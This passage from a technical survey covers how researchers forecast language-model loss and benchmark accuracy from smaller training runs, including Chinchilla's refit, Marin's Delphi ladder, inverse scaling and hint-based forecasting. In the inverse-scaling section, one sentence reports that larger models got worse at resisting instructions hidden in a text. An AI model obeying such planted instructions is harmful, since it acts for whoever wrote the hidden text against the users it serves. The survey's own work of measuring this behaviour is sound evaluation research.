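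Their remedy is conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the errors of earlier forecasts instead of a theoretical distribution. Intervals meant to cover 90% then covered 89.7%. The earlier forecasts must resemble the new one, and *Practical Scaling Laws* explains that researchers extrapolating in compute must therefore take the errors from runs that also lie along the compute axis. A 90% interval requires at least nine such errors, and a 95% interval at least 19. A family with four or five model sizes provides too few.

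### The re-analysis of Chinchilla

More runs do not help if the fitting goes wrong. DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses of several hundred runs and published these constants:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original graphs and repeated the fit. The published formula did not fit those data well, and it disagreed with DeepMind's own two other methods of finding the best model size. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 runs, whereas DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. Members of the DeepMind team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best constants. The new fit was

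L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2085 / D^0.37

The two formulas predict similar losses near the data. For Chinchilla itself, with 70B parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.94 and the new fit 1.97. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.80 and the new fit 1.88. If the new constants are right, no model could reach a loss of 1.80, because it is below the new fit's floor.

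At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give a best model size near 40B parameters, while the new ones give about 72B, almost exactly the size DeepMind trained. The error did little harm to the model because DeepMind had also relied on its other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the main results hold under sizable changes to the inputs, although some changes make the best ratio of tokens to parameters trend up or down instead of staying flat.

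### Different curves that fit equally well

Even when the fitting program has no fault like DeepMind's, very different curves may fit the data about equally well. The usual procedure starts a search from thousands of combinations of constants, improves each one step by step, and keeps only the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula this way to four published sets of runs, including those for Llama 3 and Delphi, using 3,125 starting points for each. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the forecasts for up to 300 times the largest compute in the data.

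The rival curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The disagreement looks larger in compute than in loss because the curves are nearly flat at that distance. In the invented example, increasing compute 14-fold from 10²³ FLOPs lowers the loss by about 0.16, or 7%. However, the difference in compute may matter more to a developer deciding whether to pay for the run.

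Some of the disagreement came from incomplete searches. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a slower method, which is guaranteed to find the lowest possible error, to show that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above it. The method divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any constants in a box could give. If that error is worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the whole box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation.

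Even a perfect search would leave some ambiguity. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the lowest possible error differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted for the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all near-best fits, which their method can also calculate.

Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness with real training runs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula several times, each with a fresh sample of 128 runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes, but their floors varied widely. Far enough from the data, the floors determine how two scaling laws compare.

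The assumption about the loss floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. "Pre-norm" models have them before each main block, and "post-norm" models have them after it. When each design was fitted with its own floor, the curves crossed and predicted that post-norm would do better beyond the tested sizes, but when both shared one floor, pre-norm stayed better. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the runs which assumption was right, so they chose pre-norm because it did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

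### Small models that lie off the trend

Random errors partly cancel across runs, but errors that depend on size tilt the whole curve. In the straight-line fit with four runs, the forecast at 10²³ FLOPs is a weighted sum of the four results:

| Run | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the forecast at 10²³ | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

If poor settings raise the smallest model's loss by 1%, the fitted line becomes too steep and the forecast falls by 0.8%. An error in the largest run's loss becomes 1.3 times as large in the forecast, while an error in the run at 10¹⁹ hardly changes it.

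Small models are especially prone to such errors because good settings are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning it takes to see a scaling law. When they tried four random combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16 they could not estimate it reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less, but lowering the learning rate towards the end of training still cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%. Different ways of counting parameters had little effect.

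Errors of this kind misled the field for two years. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded from small models that parameters should grow much faster than training data, so OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind later found that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al.) reproduced the OpenAI result and traced the difference to three causes. The OpenAI analysis left out the last layer's computation, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and did not adjust the optimizer's settings to each scale. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with DeepMind's.

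Model families released for other purposes give even rougher forecasts. When Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the largest model in each family from the smaller ones, their best error was typically 4%. In the Pythia family, the smallest models did not help predict the largest, and the 2.8B model was so far off the trend that including it made some fits worse. Choshen and colleagues attribute much of the error to differences between seeds, which they estimate at up to 4% of the loss. The repeated runs described earlier varied by only about 0.1% when well tuned, so inconsistent recipes and unstable runs probably account for more of the error than ordinary seed variation does.

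A forecast with a 4% error can still be useful, because assuming that the largest model will do no better than the best smaller one gave errors of about 18% on average.

### Delphi's forecast

Marin's Delphi ladder shows what is possible when a team designs its small runs for extrapolation from the start. The team fitted its scaling law to the smaller budgets, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) counts 81 runs in the fit and seven held-out runs at the three larger budgets, repeats included. The largest held-out run used 10²³ FLOPs, about 300 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

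The team preregistered its forecast by publishing it before the result was known. This rules out the common self-deception of trying several formulas after the run and reporting the one that would have worked. According to Marin, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss.

Much of the work went into a recipe that turns any compute budget into a complete set of training settings. Every model has the same basic architecture, borrowed from Alibaba's Qwen3, and trains on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays level, and falls to zero over the last 20%. Longer runs use lower learning rates, scaled by a factor that halves each time the number of training tokens grows tenfold. The optimizer keeps each weight matrix at its initial overall magnitude, which removes weight decay, a setting the team would otherwise have had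 to tune at every scale.

The team also tuned on a scale few others have matched. Li and Liu describe a sweep of 3,737 small runs over seven optimizer settings, spread across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. That is about 156 runs per combination. Lourie and colleagues got an imprecise law with 64 and an accurate one with 256.

The interval formula suggests that an error of 0.2% was good but not a fluke. For a straight line through seven evenly spaced budgets over Delphi's range, the standard error of a forecast at 10²³ is about 2.3 residual standard deviations. If careful tuning leaves only seed noise of about 0.1% of the loss, a typical miss would be roughly 0.2%. The calculation is idealized because it ignores the floor, but it still shows why small runs need to be consistent. With a scatter of 1%, the same design would typically miss by more than 2%.

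Delphi is also one of the four data sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that widely different curves fitted equally well. Their result is compatible with Marin's because they fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula, which has to describe every combination of parameters and tokens, whereas Marin needed the loss only for models of the best size at each budget. Li and Liu report an error of 0.149 for a Chinchilla fit on the same ladder, about eight times the 0.018 for Marin's forecast. An accurate forecast therefore depended on the choice of formula as well as a good recipe.

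Even on this ladder, some kinds of loss are harder to extrapolate than others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the loss on worked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems in bits per byte of text. The fit of this loss against compute became inaccurate as more of the large models were held out, and small errors in the loss led to large errors in predicted accuracy.

### Other tests at a distance

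One accurate forecast is limited evidence. Marin has since repeated the exercise with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129B parameters, 16B of them active for each token, and a preregistered loss of 2.252. The run ended with a lower loss, which is better for the model but still an error in the forecast.

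A much larger Marin run, with about 535B parameters and 23B active, gave an early test of two forecasting methods. The project's official scaling law extrapolated from four smaller runs. Li and Liu used TabPFN, a general-purpose statistical model, and gave it both the four smaller runs and the first five loss measurements from the large run, which covered 3.84% of its training. Over the next 14 checkpoints, the official law was off by 0.058 on average and TabPFN by 0.022. When TabPFN had only the four smaller runs, its average error was 0.079, so its advantage came from the large run's early measurements. The 14 checkpoints reached only 14.6% of the way through training, so they do not show which forecast of the final loss was better.

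The broadest test comes from researchers at Columbia University, the Toyota Research Institute and a dozen other institutions, who trained 104 models with between 11M and 6.9B parameters on three data sets. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal for the training budget, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The team therefore wrote the loss as a function of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

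L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) / C^η

This is the Chinchilla formula with its two exponents set equal, which leaves four constants instead of five. The researchers used it to predict the loss of a 6.9B model with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the usual ratio. The small runs used for each prediction took 300 times less compute than training the larger model.

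They also predicted the models' average error on a set of downstream tasks, this time from experiments with 20 times less compute. A second formula, with three more constants, converted loss into average error. An average is much easier to predict than a single score, because a task that improves early can offset one that improves late. A small model also already scored well above chance on the 17 tasks in the main average. The result is good evidence that overall performance follows loss, but it provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack.

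### Choosing which models to train

Choshen and colleagues advise training about five models of different sizes. The compute formula has three constants, so five runs leave two to test it. They also found that using larger models improves predictions, but only slightly and not always. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's loss with an error below 10%. In Pythia, predictions for a model 34 times larger were reliable when the fit included enough other models.

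Checkpoints can supply more data for the same compute. Choshen and colleagues got better fits from losses recorded throughout training than from final losses alone, as long as they excluded the start of training. For OPT and Pythia, excluding losses from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. That cutoff suits families trained on well over 100 billion tokens, but it would discard some Delphi runs completely, including the 6.7B model that trained on 7 billion tokens.

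Checkpoints are also saved before the final drop in the learning rate, which lowers the loss considerably, so mixing them with finished runs can bias a forecast. Lourie and colleagues obtained a 98% improvement by lowering the learning rate, which suggests that the bias can be serious. Checkpoints are safest when every run in the fit follows the same learning rate schedule and the researchers compare losses from the same stage of it.

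A developer with very little compute can borrow constants from another model family. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from published work and estimated the rest from a single smaller model's checkpoints. This predicted the loss of the 7B OLMo model from a 1B one with an error below 1%, but for OPT's 175B model the error was 37% when they started from the 8.7B model, 25% from 13B and 15% from 30B. They could not have told from the small model's data whether the error would be small or large. A safer option, which takes more compute, is to train the target model itself for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolate from there.

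How to space the sizes is less settled, and Choshen and colleagues left the question open. Lourie and colleagues argue that a few well-separated sizes are more informative than many close together. In their comparison of normalization layers, they fitted the law at 4M and 34M parameters and checked it at 134M. The interval formula supports wide spacing because S grows with the square of the range, but detecting a bend requires sizes in the middle.

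Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute into tuning runs at each model size. The number of runs depends on the size's weight in the forecast and the compute each run takes. The smallest size should get many runs because it has a large weight and its runs take almost no compute. Sizes near the middle of the range can be tuned less carefully because their errors barely affect the forecast. The largest size also has a large weight, but each run takes a lot of compute, and larger models are easier to tune. They have not yet tried the plan in practice.

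*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares such plans. Each method selects which runs to add, and the benchmark measures how far the method's estimate of the best model size is from the true optimum as the compute used for small runs increases. One method it tests resembles Delphi's design, with compute budgets spaced at equal ratios and a range of model sizes at each budget.

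## Extrapolating task performance beyond the largest tested model

A model's task accuracy can be hard to predict even when its loss is forecast accurately. Loss falls a little with each increase in scale, so even the smallest models in a family help to estimate its curve. But accuracy on a hard task can stay near zero for most of the family, then climb steeply and level off near its maximum. On some tasks, it falls before it rises. Forecasts of accuracy have come within two or three points of the actual score under favourable conditions, but one was off by 88 points.

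### Why flat scores do not constrain a forecast

Suppose that three models trained with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs each answer 100 questions and get all of them wrong. The developer wants to know how a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would do. One possible set of S-shaped curves is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (T/C)^1.5)

where C is training compute and T is the compute at which accuracy reaches 50%. The table shows how likely three scores of zero would be for different values of T.

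| T, in FLOPs | Chance that all three small models score zero | Accuracy at 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22.5 | 56% | 85% |
| 10²³ | 90% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 99.7% | 3% |
| no rise at any scale | 100% | 0% |

The three scores are compatible with every row. A curve that never rises fits best, but hardly better than one that reaches 50% at 10²³ FLOPs. Testing even smaller models would not help distinguish the curves, because they are all closer to zero there. Adding questions would help only to test for an early rise. If each model got 2,000 questions wrong, the first row would become very unlikely and the second would have a probability of 13%, but the third would still have a probability of 94%.

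Forecasts from flat scores have been both too high and too low. In a test in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, an S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32B model would get almost everything right on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. On Marin's Delphi ladder, a curve fitted to the three smallest compute budgets overestimated the largest model's GSM8K score, while a curve fitted to all budgets up to 10²⁰ FLOPs underestimated it by 13 points.

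Wei uses the same point to defend the idea of emergent abilities. Wei adds that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute, but gives no measurements for models spaced that closely.

Scores near the top of the scale cause a milder problem. The highest achievable accuracy may be below 100% because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. If it is 90% and the formula assumes 100%, forecasts for very large models will be up to ten percentage points too high.

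### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the trend

Multiple-choice accuracy can be hard to forecast even when models score above chance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer, among everything the model could write.
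2. Divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. Give one point if the correct option has the highest probability, and none otherwise.

They used models and checkpoints from five families and measured how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute after each step. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions after the first step but only 40% after the second. The third step weakened the correlations further.

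The wrong options cause the loss of predictability. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the whole remaining 60%. A forecast therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the correct one. The wrong options' probabilities also tended to rise with compute, but they varied by orders of magnitude among cases where the correct option had the same probability. The Brier score depends on the wrong options too, so it did not restore the correlation, although it had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results.

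Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out across a benchmark. They are right that the average probability of the correct options does not determine accuracy. If every correct option had a probability of 40%, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. But accuracy over thousands of questions could still follow a smooth curve. The researchers measured correlations on single questions and did not forecast the scores of held-out models.

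### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

The simplest method ignores these intermediate steps and fits a curve to accuracy itself. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested it at Apple with the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same S-shaped curve that the *Mirage* paper used to illustrate exact match, with compute in place of parameters.

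For example, if rescaled accuracy is 10% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 25% at 10²¹, −ln Q falls from 2.30 to 1.39, or by a factor of 0.60. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.60 again, to 0.83, which corresponds to an accuracy of 43%. Other curves through the same two points give different forecasts, and the differences grow with distance:

| Curve through 10% and 25% | 6.7 times the larger run's compute | 10 times | 100 times |
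|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on the logarithmic axis | 37% | 40% | 55% |
| Power law for −ln Q | 40% | 43% | 61% |
| Logistic | 45% | 50% | 75% |

The Apple team fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. All the models in this test were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, where the held-out models scored around 58%. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the error was 1.5 points, but the scores were so low that this was 13% of the actual value.

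Before fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores vary more and disturb the fit. Many of these runs would have been unusable anyway, since a score at or below chance gives a Q of zero or less, which has no logarithm. The method therefore works only after an ability has begun to appear. Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

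That amount also depends on the training data. The main runs used a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance in code and mathematics, even with budgets up to the same 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### Predicting loss first, then accuracy

The two-stage method makes use of weak models by going through loss. A researcher first fits loss against compute and extrapolates it to the large model. A second curve, fitted to models with known loss and accuracy, converts the predicted loss L into a score. It is often logistic:

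accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the lowest score, usually chance, and a is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k controls how steeply accuracy rises. Meta used this approach to forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3, but measured loss on the correct answers instead of on general text.

Models that score at chance can be used to fit the first curve, because their loss still improves. Fitting the second curve requires some models that score above chance, though these can come from other families.

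The method's weakness is that small errors in predicted loss can become large errors in predicted accuracy. In the earlier example with PaLM's sizes, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss would change the predicted accuracy by almost five points on average. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the approaches on their own runs, the two-stage forecasts had average errors of 4.4 points with a straight line in the second stage and 4.7 with a logistic curve. Their direct formula had an error of 1.5 points.

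The conversion also depends on which text the researcher uses to measure loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. A curve that predicts accuracy from loss may therefore not hold for models trained on different text.

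### Broken power laws

None of the formulas so far can describe a trend that changes direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that can, by joining several power laws smoothly. With a single bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error rate or another measure of performance and x is scale. The constant a is the value that y approaches with unlimited scale, if performance keeps improving. On logarithmic axes, y − a follows a nearly straight line with slope −c₀ well below scale d, and another with slope −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. One break requires six constants, and each further break adds three.

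Whether small models can reveal a coming bend depends on f. Far below d, the last factor in the formula is almost exactly 1, so c₁, d and f have no visible effect on the data. For c₁ = 1, the table shows how much the bend has already reduced y − a at different distances from d.

| Scale x | Gradual bend (f = 1) | Sharp bend (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d/100 | 1% | practically zero |
| d/10 | 9% | 0.0002% |
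| d/2 | 33% | 0.6% |
| d | 50% | 13% |

If the bend is gradual, precise measurements could detect it in models ten times smaller than d. If it is sharp, even a model half the size of d deviates by only 0.6%, which is too little for an ordinary benchmark to measure. Detecting a small deviation would still not be enough to make a forecast, because a large bend far away and a small one nearby can have the same effect on the tested models.

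The published tests mostly cover bends that have already begun. Unless they note otherwise, Caballero and colleagues fit the formula to points around a bend and use it to forecast performance at larger scales. Compared with four simpler formulas, it extrapolated most accurately on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. This is good evidence that the formula can extrapolate a bend already visible in the data, but no evidence that it can predict one that hasn't yet appeared.

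A close fit is also weaker evidence for this formula than for a simpler one, because with enough breaks it can match any smooth curve. In the Apple test, a version with one break had an average error of 2.5 points, slightly worse than the two-constant formula. Each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the broken power law had an error of 0.4 points and the two-constant formula 2.6. On GSM8K, their errors were 8.1 and 5.6 points. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolating to larger scales from any single best-fitting curve of this kind is inherently uncertain.

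### Learned predictors

Researchers can train a neural network on many past scaling curves instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 144 public training runs of models between 90M and 1B parameters, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network predicts a range of likely scores for a model's later checkpoint. Its inputs are the model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the amount of compute between them, and the probability the model gives to each token in a long sample of text. It uses the separate probabilities because averaging them into a single loss discards information.

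In the tests, the network received the first 20% of a new training run and predicted accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves that converted loss into accuracy. The logistic curves used the true loss at every later checkpoint, so their errors came entirely from converting loss into accuracy. The network's 80% prediction ranges were also fairly reliable, containing 77.6% of the results.

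Most of the advantage came from the run's earlier scores, which the logistic curves did not use. A version of the network given only those scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Results also varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, the network's error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always guessing the average score in the training data. On BoolQ, it was 5.3, compared with 7.0.

This method cannot forecast a model's performance before its training begins. The network made good predictions for Pythia models of up to 12B parameters, far larger than those it was trained on, but only after being given data from the first fifth of each training run. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, so it may not work for tasks in which the model writes out an answer.

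*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also forecasts later scores from early checkpoints. Its metrics measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution, with more weight on the most informative tokens. Across an 18-fold increase in compute, forecasts based on these metrics had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

### Why the published results seem to disagree

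Lourie, Hu and Cho report the most pessimistic figure. They re-examined 46 tasks from the 104-model study of loss and average task error described earlier, and only 18 (39%) followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, had no clear trend, or rose in an S-shape.

The proxy-metrics paper cites Lourie, Hu and Cho as showing that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably. That goes beyond the evidence, because they sorted curves by shape and did not test forecasts for held-out models. Their scheme counts an S-shaped rise as irregular, although a logistic curve might predict its later part well. A trend that is straight across the tested models could also bend beyond the largest one.

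The shape of a curve also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction in the 104-model study but improved steadily in a second set of models, which were tested with a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, the second set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The way researchers ran the tests may therefore explain some of the 61% of tasks with irregular curves, and some of the other 39% might look irregular in a different setup.

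The forecasting studies tested different tasks over different distances:

| Study | Tasks | Scores available for the forecast | Increase in compute | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 popular benchmarks | at least 5 points above chance | up to 6.7-fold | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 classification tasks | first fifth of the same run | up to 5-fold | 2.0 points |
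| *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ordinary curve | GSM8K | near zero | 1,000-fold | 13 points |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ordinary curve | GSM8K | near zero for all models below 10²² FLOPs | 10-fold | 12 points |

Both the Apple study and the Delphi forecasts include GSM8K, which helps to separate the effect of extrapolation distance from that of the noise floor. The Apple study's error was 5.6 points over a 6.7-fold increase in compute, and the ordinary Delphi forecast was off by 12 points over a similar distance, a tenfold increase. But the Apple models were trained on a mixture in which a tenth of the text was mathematical reasoning, and many of them already scored well above zero. Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less.

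The results therefore conflict much less than they appear to. Accuracy is often predictable for models slightly larger than those tested, if the training recipe stays the same and several of the tested models already perform above chance. None of these positive results shows that an ordinary curve can predict when an ability will first appear.

### Trends that change direction

Forecasts can also fail when a clear trend among small models reverses in larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse, gave awards to 11 tasks. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the good bets win and the bad bets lose in every worked example. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome does not match its odds, and it gets this wrong if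 it has learned to judge bets by their outcomes.

The competition tested models with up to 280B parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested the tasks on PaLM, whose 540B model had about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the competition. Accuracy still fell with scale on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Extrapolating the downward trend would therefore have predicted the wrong direction on most of the tasks.

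The evidence for these U-shapes is thin, since each PaLM curve has only four model sizes (1B, 8B, 62B and 540B). The 1B model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so it differs in more than size. The recovery can also be partial. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped. The same paper reports the opposite pattern on a test of resisting instructions hidden in a text, where performance improved with scale and then got worse.

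Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they score worse than chance. The largest models can ignore the distractor task. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but adding one worked example to the prompt turned all four remaining downward trends into U-shaped or flat ones, so the direction of a trend depends on the prompt as well as on scale.

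Wu and Lo (2025) use a similar idea in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* to explain why performance can stay flat before rising suddenly. They tested 56 models from many families on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and then rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled, which kept the overall score flat until both groups began to improve.

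One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the option that would be correct without "doesn't".

Some of this pattern may come from the sorting itself. Wu and Lo define a question as hard if the smaller models gave its correct answer a low probability. The smallest models give all options similar probabilities, and somewhat larger ones give less even probabilities. Sorting questions by whether the correct answer happens to get a high probability would produce one rising group and one falling group, even if the models had learned nothing useful.

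Wu and Lo also used the pattern to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. Using models below the threshold where accuracy starts to rise, it fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, then extends both to larger models. It averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy with a linear formula. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy above the threshold, while an ordinary S-shaped curve did not.

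But the researchers found the threshold using the complete data, including the rise they wanted to predict, and chose the types of curve after seeing the U-shaped patterns. A forecaster with only the small models would have neither advantage, so the method needs to be tested on models that do not yet exist.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming test before training finished. It extrapolated from models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

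For each group, the team fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate even though it extended far beyond the small models used in the fit. The method can only be used on problems that each of those models solves at least once in a large number of attempts.

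By contrast, simple extrapolation would have failed on the Hindsight Neglect task, because accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 therefore provided evidence in 2023 that performance on some tasks can be predicted from far smaller models, but also that some trends are not safe to extend.

### Measuring abilities below the noise floor

Repeated attempts, which OpenAI used, can avoid scores of zero. PassUntil, the method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, samples answers to a question until a fixed number, usually one or two, are correct. If it takes K attempts to get r correct answers, the estimated success rate is r/K.

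The method requires more attempts as the success rate falls, about a million per success when the rate is one in a million. With only one or two successes per question, each estimate is very rough, so a useful average requires many questions. The method does not suit multiple-choice tests, because random guessing also produces correct answers there.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* instead gives small models extra training on the task. This shifts the point at which scores leave the noise floor, so that weaker models begin to succeed. The researchers repeat the process with different amounts of task data, D, and fit the formula

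E = k × (log D)^α + c

where E is the point at which scores begin to rise and k, α and c are constants. They then reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a forecast for models without the extra training. They also calculate a range of uncertainty for that forecast. The weak step is the last one, because the formula has to hold well below the amounts of task data used to fit it.

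Easier tests can serve a similar purpose. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that used simpler tasks, chosen because their scores correlate with later success on harder ones. The research found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but still somewhat predictable.

### Forecasting with hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, from researchers at Stanford, makes the original test easier by degrees. Each model receives a hint of adjustable strength H, where zero means the ordinary test. The researchers used three kinds of hint:

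- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, without the final answer.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes a whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger "teacher" model influences the choice of each token. The teacher's scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by H, are added to the model's own.

Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became stronger. With half the words of each solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. The researchers then fitted one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

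accuracy = the larger of F and l + (u − l) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃)

F is the noise floor, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The hint and compute terms are added inside the brackets, so a stronger hint has the same effect as more compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, for example, increasing H by 0.25 would be equivalent to multiplying compute by ten. Scores with hints show how quickly small models improve with compute, even when their ordinary scores are flat. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model on the original test.

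For the Delphi ladder, the researchers used logit mixing and fitted the formula to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. Their forecast for the 10²³ FLOP model was within three points of its actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. The ordinary curve, fitted to the same models without hints, was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOPs.

The result depended on having several training runs at each budget. The team averaged three seeds at every budget except the largest, which had one. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when the fit used only the original run at each budget. The target score also comes from a single run, so part of the remaining error could be due to chance.

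The method also did well beyond Delphi. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, including the Delphi ladder, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. For the Qwen2.5 forecast that had been wrong by 88 points, the error with hints was 3.0. These figures come from averaging the truncation and masking forecasts. On Delphi, one was much too low and the other much too high when extrapolating far, so the average may be accurate partly by luck. All the large models also existed before the researchers made these forecasts, unlike in OpenAI's HumanEval test.

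Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution for every problem. Logit mixing requires a capable teacher model with the same tokenizer as the tested model. For Delphi, the teacher was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with the worked solution in its prompt. When the researchers used the largest model in the fit as the teacher for other model families, the forecasts were poor.

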